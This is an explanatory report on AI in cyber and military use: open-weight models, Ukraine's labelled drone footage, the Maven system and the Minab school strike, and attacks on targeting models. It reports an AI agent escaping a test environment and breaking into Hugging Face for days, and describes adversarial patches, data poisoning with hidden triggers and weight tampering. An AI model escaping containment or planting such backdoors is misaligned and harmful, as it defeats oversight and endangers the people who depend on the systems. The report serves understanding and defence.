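Restricting access to a model helps only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its maker can't monitor its use or withdraw it. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, was only four to seven months behind the leading models, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, followed in July. British and American government testers found it better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2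 but well below the best models.

The gap may be smaller in practice because a model's results also depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and keeps it on task. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with a good harness and older models that anyone could buy. That weakens the case for restricting models that find flaws, but the case for restricting models that build exploits is stronger because Mythos Preview was much further ahead at building them.

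Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym when an agent escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where it stayed for about two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial models for help, but the safeguards blocked their requests because the material looked like an attack. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

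Governments have the same worry on a larger scale. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that another country can revoke it. It adds that organisations with old systems and small budgets face stronger attackers but can't use AI defences. Aspen Digital wants the US government to give operators of critical infrastructure tools, training and help checking the results, since a scanner alone would leave them with thousands of findings they can't judge.

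The National Academies think restrictions can give defenders time but won't last. If open models catch up in four to seven months, a typical organisation can install a patch before then, since Verizon's median is 43 days, provided the maker has the patch ready at the start. Hospital equipment that takes the average 491 days to patch would remain vulnerable for nine months to a year after the open models had caught up.

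## How the war in Ukraine becomes training data

Schmidt was right that the war is producing data for military AI, at least for machines that recognise targets and steer towards them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has built a collection of 5 million labelled pictures from the front, and in 2026 opened it to companies and then to allies. The pictures are much less useful for the battle-planning computer he also wanted, because they don't record how an enemy responds to each move.

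### From the front to a new model

A Ukrainian crew might fly a small drone over a wood and film a Russian truck parked under a net. The video would stream live to Vezha, the streaming service of Delta, a system Ukraine has been developing since 2016. Delta combines reports, sensor readings and video, and shows enemy positions on a digital map that soldiers can open on a phone or tablet. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, so people can't watch all the footage.

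CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the fullest account of what happens next. The Washington think tank based it on dozens of interviews and on evidence up to 2024. Software ranks the live streams by activity, moving those from drones over empty fields down the list. Several analysts can watch one stream together and log what they see. For the truck, they add a screenshot and its position on the map.

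The log entry helps soldiers find the truck, but a model needs more precise examples. Somebody has to open a frame of the video, draw a box around the truck and choose its type from a list. Volunteers and private companies do much of this labelling because the ministry doesn't have enough people. They follow rules from Avengers, a team that began as volunteers in 2022 and now works on Delta. Without common rules, one person might draw the box around the whole net and another around the visible bumper, and the model would learn from contradictory labels.

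Labelling 5 million frames at one minute each would take about forty people a year. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning the data and training the model always take the most time and money, and that good labels matter far more than a good model.

In training, the model receives the frame without the box and predicts where the truck is. The training program compares the prediction with the human's box and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next prediction is likely to be closer. It repeats this over thousands of frames or more. A drone maker can ask for frames like those its drones will capture, for example from the same height and with the same type of camera. Avengers found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. Small models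 also fit on the cheap chips that drones carry.

Avengers then tests the model on pictures that it never uses for training. Otherwise, a model could score well just by memorising that particular wood. The test set includes pictures of a given tank in other colours, in bushes and under an anti-drone net.

The finished model can run on the ministry's computers, where it marks targets in Vezha's streams, or on the drone itself. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that contains a camera, a small computer and a trained model. Fitting it to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. Once the model is in use, new footage shows which trucks it found and which it missed. Analysts can label the misses and retrain the model.

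Nobody has published how long this whole loop takes for video. The nearest figure comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by sound. Zvook needs about a week to record enough examples of a new type of drone, and then its engineers retrain the model and update every station remotely. Video probably takes longer, because people have to mark the objects in each frame and the model may have to work on several types of drone.

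### The collections and their rules

Only a tiny part of what drones film ever becomes a labelled example. Five million frames is less than two days of continuous video at 30 frames a second. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had 2 million hours by December 2024, its founder Oleksandr Dmitriev told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. About six terabytes arrived every day, according to DroneXL (2024). The comparison is inexact because the labelled frames come mostly from Delta, not OCHI. Labellers also have good reason to choose only a few frames from each flight, since one second of a parked truck looks much like the next.

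| Collection | Who runs it | Contents | Who can use it for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs | Ministry of Defence | 5 million labelled frames of ground and air targets | Approved Ukrainian companies, Britain and Denmark |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme | Daylight and thermal images of drones and other air targets | More than 100 Ukrainian companies |
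| OCHI | A Ukrainian non-profit | 2 million hours of drone video by December 2024 | Unclear |
| EView | Enabled Intelligence, an American company | More than 500,000 hours of labelled drone video from Ukraine, among other data | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries |

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that Brave1 built the Dataroom with several ministries, the armed forces and the American data-analysis company Palantir. The Dataroom's main purpose is to help interceptor drones find Shahed drones. By May 2026, companies were using it to train more than 80 models, The Insider reported.

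Avengers Labs covers a wider range of targets and is the collection that Ukraine is opening to allies. Mykhailo Fedorov promised allies access in January 2026, a week after he became defence minister, and called the data one of Kyiv's "cards" in negotiations, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. The government approved the scheme on 12 March, and Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported the decision the same day. Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026) described the scheme as an "experimental project".

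Ukrainian companies got access in August. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, sets out the main conditions. A company can't have owners or managers with Russian ties, own a business in Russia, be under sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. An eligible company signs a licence and trains its model on the ministry's platform.

Britain was the first foreign partner. The two governments signed an agreement on 24 August, and a month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, especially for drones that keep working without radio contact or satellite navigation. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the Ukrainians anonymise the data, release it after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting, and don't let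 anyone download it. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but not the platform itself.

Denmark followed in November under similar rules, according to *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) noted that the Danish announcement did not say which military tasks the new models would perform or when they would be ready. These agreements are too recent to show whether they improve an ally's model.

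A company can also buy footage without going through the ministry. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reported in June that Enabled Intelligence was offering its collection as ready for training. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, would not say where the video came from. Half a million hours at 30 frames a second is 54 billion frames, too many for people to have labelled by hand, so either software did most of the labelling or the labels cover only a small selection.

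More data sharing may follow. A draft plan from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation sets December 2026 as the date for a Defence Data Coordination Center, which would handle secure exchanges within Ukraine and with other countries.

### Russia's footage

Schmidt spoke of lessons emerging "between Russia and Ukraine", but much less is known about what Russia does with its recordings. Russia also flies large numbers of drones, and both armies use AI to identify targets. In March 2026, two analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia was behind in organising the resulting data. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that Russia was still trying to develop an equivalent of Delta. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, described a "patchwork" of systems, mostly for senior commanders rather than soldiers at the front.

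Storage is part of the problem. Stepanenko said that Russia had relied heavily on Western servers, which made it hard to save the footage from every drone, and that it now needed its own cloud or a partner's. China could provide one.

Both analysts study Russia from outside and could miss a Russian system that worked well, since it would probably be secret. Being less organised also hinders some uses of the data more than others. A Russian drone company can train a decent recogniser on a few thousand good pictures of Ukrainian vehicles, without a national archive. It would be much harder to study a whole campaign from recordings scattered among hundreds of units.

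### What each use needs from the data

To learn to recognise a truck, a model needs frames in which someone has marked the truck. Each labelled frame is a complete example, even if nobody knows who was driving or why. Avengers Labs mostly contains labelled frames like these.

Guiding a drone in its last seconds of flight is a different task, because the pilot has usually chosen the target already. The software has to track that target, such as a truck, while it turns, grows larger in the picture or passes behind a tree. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its $50 to $100 module does this. The pilot flips a switch, and one algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

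Short stretches of video suit this task better than single frames. The footage Ukraine is making available shows drivers swerving and soldiers leaping out of trenches as drones dive at them, according to DroneXL (2026). A guidance system can use this footage to learn how a vehicle is likely to move when its driver sees a drone. Each clip, however, records only one enemy's reaction over a few seconds.

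The reactions that matter for a battle plan take days and involve thousands of people. Suppose a general wants to know what a Russian brigade will do if it loses a bridge. Useful examples would record the brigade's position and supplies before an earlier attack, what the Ukrainians did, where the Russians moved over the following days, and whether their supplies recovered. Somebody would have to link these records by time, place and unit. Even a thousand hours of footage with the trucks correctly labelled would not be enough, because the labels don't connect a truck to the loss of a bridge days earlier.

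Examples are also much scarcer, because an attack on a bridge yields only one, while a single flight can yield thousands of frames. And commanders attack where they expect to succeed, so a model trained only on their attacks would learn little about the ones they rejected. Ideally, the records would include the rejected attacks and the reasons for rejecting them.

Some of this information does exist in Ukraine:

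- Delta's Mission Control module records drone crews' launch sites, routes and assigned tasks. The system also logs more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.
- The Ukrainian company Griselda uses AI to transcribe intercepted Russian conversations and find connections between the people, places and events in them. The intercepts might reveal some of the enemy's orders.
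- PRISMA, which Ukraine's military intelligence agency uses for long-range drone attacks, records the routes of earlier drones, where Russia intercepted them and what its air defences did. It then looks for weak points and suggests new routes.

PRISMA comes closest to what Schmidt described, because its records link a Ukrainian move to a Russian response and a result. This is possible because the problem is narrow. Unlike a ground offensive, each drone flight has a known route, either gets through or doesn't, and resembles many earlier flights.

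The Ministry of Defence also says that Delta already forecasts enemy actions. In March 2026 the ministry opened a centre, A1, whose tasks include such forecasting. It has not published a measure of the forecasts' accuracy. "Forecasting" can also mean something simpler than predicting a general's intentions. For example, a Ukrainian air-defence app uses people's sightings to predict where a drone or missile will fly over the next few minutes.

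No country is known to be sharing linked records of orders, moves and outcomes. The announced contents of Avengers Labs are labelled frames and sensor data about objects. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that, according to a defence source, Britain is considering the platform for "decision support" as well as for identifying targets. But that term would also cover a system that only picks which of three tanks an officer should look at first. Governments might share campaign records and would have good reason to keep that secret. On the public evidence, though, Schmidt's remark about data is true of finding and hitting targets but is still mostly a hope for planning.

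### How much better the drones have become

In *The Fog of AI War*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2026) writes that AI retrained on classified battlefield data has increased Ukrainian drones' engagement rates. The commentary gives no figure for the increase and doesn't explain how it was measured.

CSIS does give figures for something similar. Its interviews suggest that drones hit their targets 10% to 20% of the time when a pilot steers all the way, and 70% to 80% of the time when software takes over at the end. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones may now take one or two. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although its ranges imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times.

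These numbers come from interviews, some of them with manufacturers, rather than from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30% to 50% of the time by hand. If good crews got the new drones first, part of the apparent gain comes from their skill. Software that hits 75% of the time is slightly less than twice as accurate as a skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time. A "hit" also may not destroy the target, because a drone can strike a tank but miss its weak spot.

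Even if the improvement is as large as CSIS says, it doesn't measure the value of combat data. Much of the improvement comes from letting the drone steer itself after jamming has cut the radio link, and software can follow a patch of pixels without being trained on combat data. ZIR's model, trained on openly available data, can lock on to a vehicle a kilometre away. To find out what the secret data adds, someone would have to train the same model with and without it, then fly both versions against the same targets. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

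The ministry says a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, across more than 100,000 drone streams a month. It has not said how it tested this, and the percentage leaves out false alarms. Suppose 100 vehicles appear in a day's video and the system finds 70 of them. Its detection rate is 70% whether it also mistakes 30 bushes for vehicles or 630, but with 30 most of its alerts are correct, and with 630 nine out of ten are wrong.

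The true share of "all enemy targets" that the system finds is probably below 70%, because the testers can only count vehicles that a person or another sensor eventually found. A tank that everyone missed doesn't lower the score. A system that finds two vehicles in three without getting tired is still a great help when there are thousands of streams a day and not enough people to watch them.

Ukraine's air defence has improved too. The Insider reports that Ukraine raised the share of Shaheds it intercepted from 83% to 91% in six months, so the share getting through fell by almost half. Companies train interceptor drones on the Brave1 data, and the ministry says that real data makes them significantly more accurate. But Ukraine was also reorganising its air defences at the time, and no published figure separates the effect of better training data from that of more interceptors.

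### What the cameras leave out

Every labelled frame comes from a place where a drone flew and a person could see something. If Russian soldiers hide a truck so well that nobody finds it, it never becomes a training example, so models are trained least on the best-hidden targets. Vezha moves quiet streams down the list, which may make this worse, because good camouflage can make a stream look quiet.

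Units also decide what to report. Delta includes a marketplace where they exchange electronic points for drones and other equipment. If they earn points for hits they can show on video, they have a reason to upload their successes first. Failed attacks also leave poorer evidence, since a jammed drone may send back only static. The ministry could partly correct this by having people label a random sample of uneventful and failed flights, though that would take labellers away from footage that looks more useful.

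The data also goes out of date. In 2022, the Avengers team trained its first models on video from fixed cameras along main roads used by Russian columns. Then the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, vehicles elsewhere stopped moving freely, and those models lost much of their value. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which a tank might be seen from above and be a few pixels wide. Since then, both armies have used inflatable tanks and new kinds of camouflage, and engineers have had to keep retraining their models. New ideas reach the front in months, sometimes weeks, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank.

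This is why the delay on shared data, which protects Ukrainian soldiers, also makes the data less useful to allies. If the delay is a few weeks, an ally can still train a model to recognize a T-72 tank from above, because the tank's appearance hardly changes. But the model won't have seen the newest decoys.

Models trained on data from Ukraine may also fail elsewhere. "Jack", another developer for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that even within Ukraine, tracking by day and tracking by night with a thermal camera each need their own training and testing. Moving from Ukraine to a desert or a jungle would be a bigger change than switching from day to night.

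The Hornet, the attack drone made by Schmidt's company, shows how closely a model can fit one war. Its neural network can identify Russian military vehicles by their black number plates and the letters V and Z that soldiers paint on them. Those clues would be useless against another army, and would stop working if the Russians painted over them. This may not matter much to Denmark and Britain, because Russia is the enemy they worry about most. An American commander focused on the Pacific would gain less from 5 million frames of Ukrainian fields and Russian trucks.

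Something similar has already happened with hardware. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around military requirements from the early 2010s, when the US was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and jamming was rarely a problem. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the X2's radio link, and Skydio had to develop a better drone, visiting Ukraine more than thirty times in the process.

Developers disagree about how much more data would help. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, credits his system's performance partly to training on "millions" of videos. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by comparing the ground with a map, thinks engineers given all this "magical data" would ask what to do with it. Both men are describing what their own products need. Streem's objection applies especially to planning, where nobody has yet specified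 which records the engineers should have.

### Who owns the footage and who profits

Ukraine's government treats the data as a national asset that it can trade. In the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, Fedorov called the exchange "win-win", with partners getting real data to train on and Ukraine getting better weapons sooner. Foreign partners' promises are often vague. In return for access, Britain promised to back Ukraine with its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Denmark's terms are a little more concrete, since its new models are supposed to serve both countries' forces.

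The ban on downloads stops companies from taking the pictures away, but they can still use the models they train in their own products, and most of the commercial value is in those models. Ukraine could ask for a copy of each model, a share of the sales or a discount on the weapons in return. The government has not published the licences, so outsiders can't tell whether it does. Such terms matter most for large foreign companies, including Schmidt's, which can sell what they learn in Ukraine to many other armies.

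Some of the benefits have little to do with the war. The first British project from the partnership uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders. The British government plans to install the system at a military site to guard against "protestors and hostile actors", and suggests airports, prisons and railways as later customers. Kant expects commercial buyers for Enabled Intelligence's drone footage, including delivery companies.

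The crews who filmed the war have a claim too. CEPA notes that Ukraine passed a law in March 2025 that lets the state transfer defence designs to private manufacturers, and another in November 2025 on who owns intellectual property created during military service. Those laws help a soldier who invents a better drone, but it is less clear how they help one whose videos help train someone else's. A model is trained on videos from thousands of crews, and nobody can say how much each video contributed. No court case over the footage seems to have become public. Crews can hardly ask Enabled Intelligence for a share of the profits if they don't know the company has their videos.

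## How AI picks targets, and how it can be fooled or attacked

Sixteen days after Schmidt told his Munich audience that AI would be the "targeting base" of every successful war, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American officers used an AI-enabled system called Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the first morning, American missiles also hit a primary school that an outdated record listed as a military site. Schmidt was right that AI would play a large part in targeting, but nine months later the war was still going on and could not be called a success.

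### From sensor to strike

Suppose an army is hunting for a missile launcher that moves between hiding places in a desert. Satellites, drones and radars collect pictures and signals. A detection model, trained on labelled pictures like those from Ukraine, marks an object that looks like a launcher. Other software matches the object with other information about the place, such as a radio call intercepted in the same valley an hour earlier. It then ranks the launcher against other possible targets and suggests which aircraft could reach it and with what weapon. An officer reviews all this and decides whether to attack. After a strike, someone compares new pictures with the old ones to see what the weapon hit and whether the launcher should stay on the target list.

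Buildings go through a different process because they don't move. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the US military handles these "deliberate targets". US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. People review each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, so object-recognition software may never be used on a building on the list, in which case the choice of target depends on whether the record is correct.

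Armies are tempted to neglect the last step, damage assessment, because they want to move on to the next target. Without it, they can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says the biggest risk is about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", which he says matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

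### Why half the alarms can be false

Suppose a detector scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers, and correctly classifies 99% of the launchers and 99% of the harmless objects. It flags 99 launchers, but it also flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless objects, which is another 99. Half of its alarms are false, even though it is 99% accurate. If only ten of the objects were launchers, it would flag about ten launchers and 100 harmless objects.

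Checking detections against other intelligence is supposed to remove the false alarms. If a second source is also 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 98 launchers and one harmless object pass both tests. But a second source won't catch a mistake it shares with the first, as when two analysts consult the same outdated database.

Real detectors can be far less accurate than 99%. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Maven may have improved a lot since then. The percentages don't separate missed targets from false alarms, which have very different consequences. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches "less than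 half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017, and Google was a contractor, though The Sociable reported that Schmidt said in Munich that "Google started it with the Pentagon". The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, gave the job to a new unit called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, so the Pentagon was already using Schmidt's phrase for the future nine years before his speech. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's first task was only to pick out vehicles, people and buildings.

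Many Google employees learned of the contract only in early 2018. Several thousand signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. At the time, Schmidt chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board and was still on the board of Google's parent company.

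Palantir later took over much of the work, and Maven grew from a tool for watching video into a program for planning strikes. Albergotti writes that officers using the Maven Smart System can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program. The system suggests targets, helps rank them, and works out details such as fuel and munitions. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, scan and summarise documents.

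In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. By then the military was using it routinely. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary from the website Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

Anthropic's Claude was one of the language models in Maven. The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the company's safeguards for military AI. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that other models had already replaced Claude (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The replacements include models from Google.

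Sankar denies that AI picks the targets and calls targeting a process. He also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 planners worked ten eight-hour days, the planning time per strike fell from four person-hours to about 14 seconds. Other people may still review each target, and Sankar has a product to sell, so the comparison probably flatters Maven. But if it is even roughly right, the planner has no time to notice that a target looks wrong. Someone in the old process might have noticed, even if checking targets wasn't their job.

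### The school in Minab

On 28 February, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars estimates the full toll at 157 to 168, and some early reports gave higher figures.

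The building once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. Satellite images from 2018 show a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

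These details come from a Bloomberg investigation, which Torpey (2026) summarised in September in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, blamed bad intelligence, outdated images and too much trust in Maven. The old record went into Maven along with those of other candidate targets, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some officers at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

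CNN had reported a different account in July. Its sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings that the intelligence was old, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts can both be true, because software can flag a record that nobody has checked for ten years without being able to detect that the building has become a school. The platform in CNN's account may also be a separate program from Maven. Whether a warning appeared matters for deciding who was at fault, because ignoring a warning is a worse mistake than wrongly assuming that one would appear.

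Albergotti argued in March that people were to blame for the strike, and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. An internet search or software that compared satellite images could have found the school. The error did begin with people, who created the record and failed to correct it. But the argument leaves out what happened once the record reached Maven, where work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening assault left less time to confirm each target.

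The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to catch such errors. Its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not hit. He said everyone there knew the lists were out of date.

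Checking each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes with a recent satellite picture and a search engine would have taken only about 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 people. The check would not catch every error, but it would reveal things like a playground beside a supposed barracks.

Torpey reports that Palantir's spokesperson denied that the company is responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting "intelligence deficiencies", and told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly already caught some anomalies. The software may have worked as the contract required in February, but the additions suggest that a safer version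 was possible.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had published none of its findings. It opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, an unnamed American official told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026). In May, the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In late June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right", and President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

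A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Attackers have that legal duty even when they use software. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision, and nobody has seriously suggested otherwise, but that approval did not protect the school.

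### In the loop and on the loop

A person "in the loop" must approve each strike before a weapon can carry it out. A person "on the loop" supervises and can step in, but the weapon can strike without approval. Schmidt told Gardels that people will increasingly be on the loop, and compared this to the way commanders have always delegated decisions to subordinates.

His first reason is that enemies jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. The drone then "either becomes useless or finishes the engagement on its own", and he expects every serious military to choose drones that can finish without an operator.

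Schmidt's own drone, the Hornet, shows how much that phrase can cover. In normal use, its software offers targets to the operator, who confirms one. If the drone loses contact, it selects a target and attacks by itself, according to The Insider. Following a truck that a pilot has already chosen is a small step towards autonomy, but choosing a new truck is a much larger one because no person has looked at it.

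Jamming also weakens the idea of a person on the loop, since he needs the same radio link to step in. Once the link is gone, he controls the drone only through the limits he set before launch, for example that it may attack only inside a certain area and during the next twenty minutes. Such limits may be enough on an empty supply road behind the Russian lines, but they won't be in a town. Armies can also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, or that crash harmlessly when they lose contact.

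His second reason is what he calls the "asymmetry of restraint". If one side's drones need a person's permission for every shot and the other side's don't, the cautious side risks losing, and its soldiers die. He compares this with the First World War, when one side used poison gas despite an earlier agreement between governments not to, and the other felt it had to follow. Schmidt presents this as a warning and doubts that democracies could keep requiring human permission for long.

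After the First World War, armies showed more restraint with poison gas. Most major powers accepted a ban on its use in 1925, and in the Second World War the main armies in Europe had large stocks of it but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was a major reason, but the example shows that armies can return to restraint after abandoning it, at least with a weapon that gives neither side a lasting advantage. Drones that attack without human approval may be more useful than gas was, which would make restraint harder.

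The harm from waiting depends on the target. An interceptor chasing a Shahed has only seconds, and a mistake will rarely kill a civilian. The building in Minab, however, had stood in the same place for years, and an army would have lost very little by spending another day checking it. Schmidt's argument therefore hardly applies to fixed targets, which made up much of the opening assault on Iran.

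The argument also assumes that the faster side gains an advantage, but the war with Iran offers little support for that. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still striking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war shows that finding targets quickly can't make up for a strategy that isn't working, though it doesn't show that slower targeting would have worked better.

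Csernatoni objects that a person can be in the loop and still have no real control. Israel's Lavender system scored tens of thousands of Palestinian men in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Analysts reportedly spent an average of twenty seconds on each recommendation, mostly to confirm that the target was male. An operator who watches a single drone and can call it off may have more control than those analysts did, although they approved every target. Csernatoni wants armies to treat the time a person needs to evaluate and overrule a recommendation as a strategic asset, and to accept that some targeting must stay slow.

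Schmidt accepts part of this. He wants people to keep control of nuclear weapons because he fears a machine that "functions exactly as designed, with bad data, and faster than anyone can stop it". What happened at Minab fits that description, though on a smaller scale.

### Altered inputs, poisoned data and tampered weights

Maven recommended a school as a target without anyone attacking the system. An enemy who wanted to cause such mistakes could change the model's inputs, its training data, or the model itself.

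In Munich, Schmidt described adversarial attacks as going into the model, which is "just a bunch of numbers", and changing the numbers until the AI does the wrong thing. Such attacks exist, but researchers usually call them tampering with the weights (the model's internal numbers). "Adversarial attack" most often refers to altering a model's inputs, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

**Altered inputs.** An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make an AI system misread it. To make one, an attacker uses the mathematics of training, but keeps the model's numbers fixed and calculates which changes to the picture would most reduce the model's confidence that it shows, say, a tank. The result is often a pattern that means nothing to a person.

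Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. An image classifier then misread it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, tried a military version of this attack by digitally adding patches to aerial pictures of large aircraft. A patch covering a small part of a plane could hide the whole plane from a detector, though the researchers did not test printed patches on real aircraft.

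These attacks work best when the attacker has the model, or one much like it. In war, the attacker may be able to recover the model from a drone that carries it on a chip and crashes in the attacker's territory. Weather, distance and camera angle weaken the pattern's effect, and the defender can retrain the model. There seems to be no confirmed public case of an army using such a patch in combat. Nets, mud and inflatable tanks are cheaper, and they fool people as well as software.

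An attacker can **poison the training data** by adding or changing examples so that the model learns something false. This can make the model less accurate in general, but a hidden trigger is more useful to the attacker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a model on road signs that included mislabeled stop signs with a small sticker on them. The model classified ordinary signs well but mistook a stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, because the test pictures had no stickers.

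A large training set doesn't necessarily protect a model from a small number of poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents could plant a trigger in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest had learned from over twenty times as much text as the smallest. The result is about text, and the trigger only made the models write gibberish, but it gives Ukraine a reason to worry about who labels its 5 million frames. A dishonest volunteer could label every truck with a certain mark on its roof as a civilian vehicle, and the Russian army could then paint that mark on its trucks. No such case has become public.

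**Tampered weights.** Schmidt described an attack that alters a model's weights, and a few changes can be enough to make the model useless. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, changed 13 of the 93 million bits that stored an image model. Its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among a thousand categories. They had to choose the bits carefully, because changing 100 at random did almost no harm.

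A subtle change to a model is more dangerous than one that makes it get everything wrong, because an operator would soon notice the second kind. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, while its score on a standard test barely changed. A targeting model with a similar edit might miss one type of launcher but recognise everything else.

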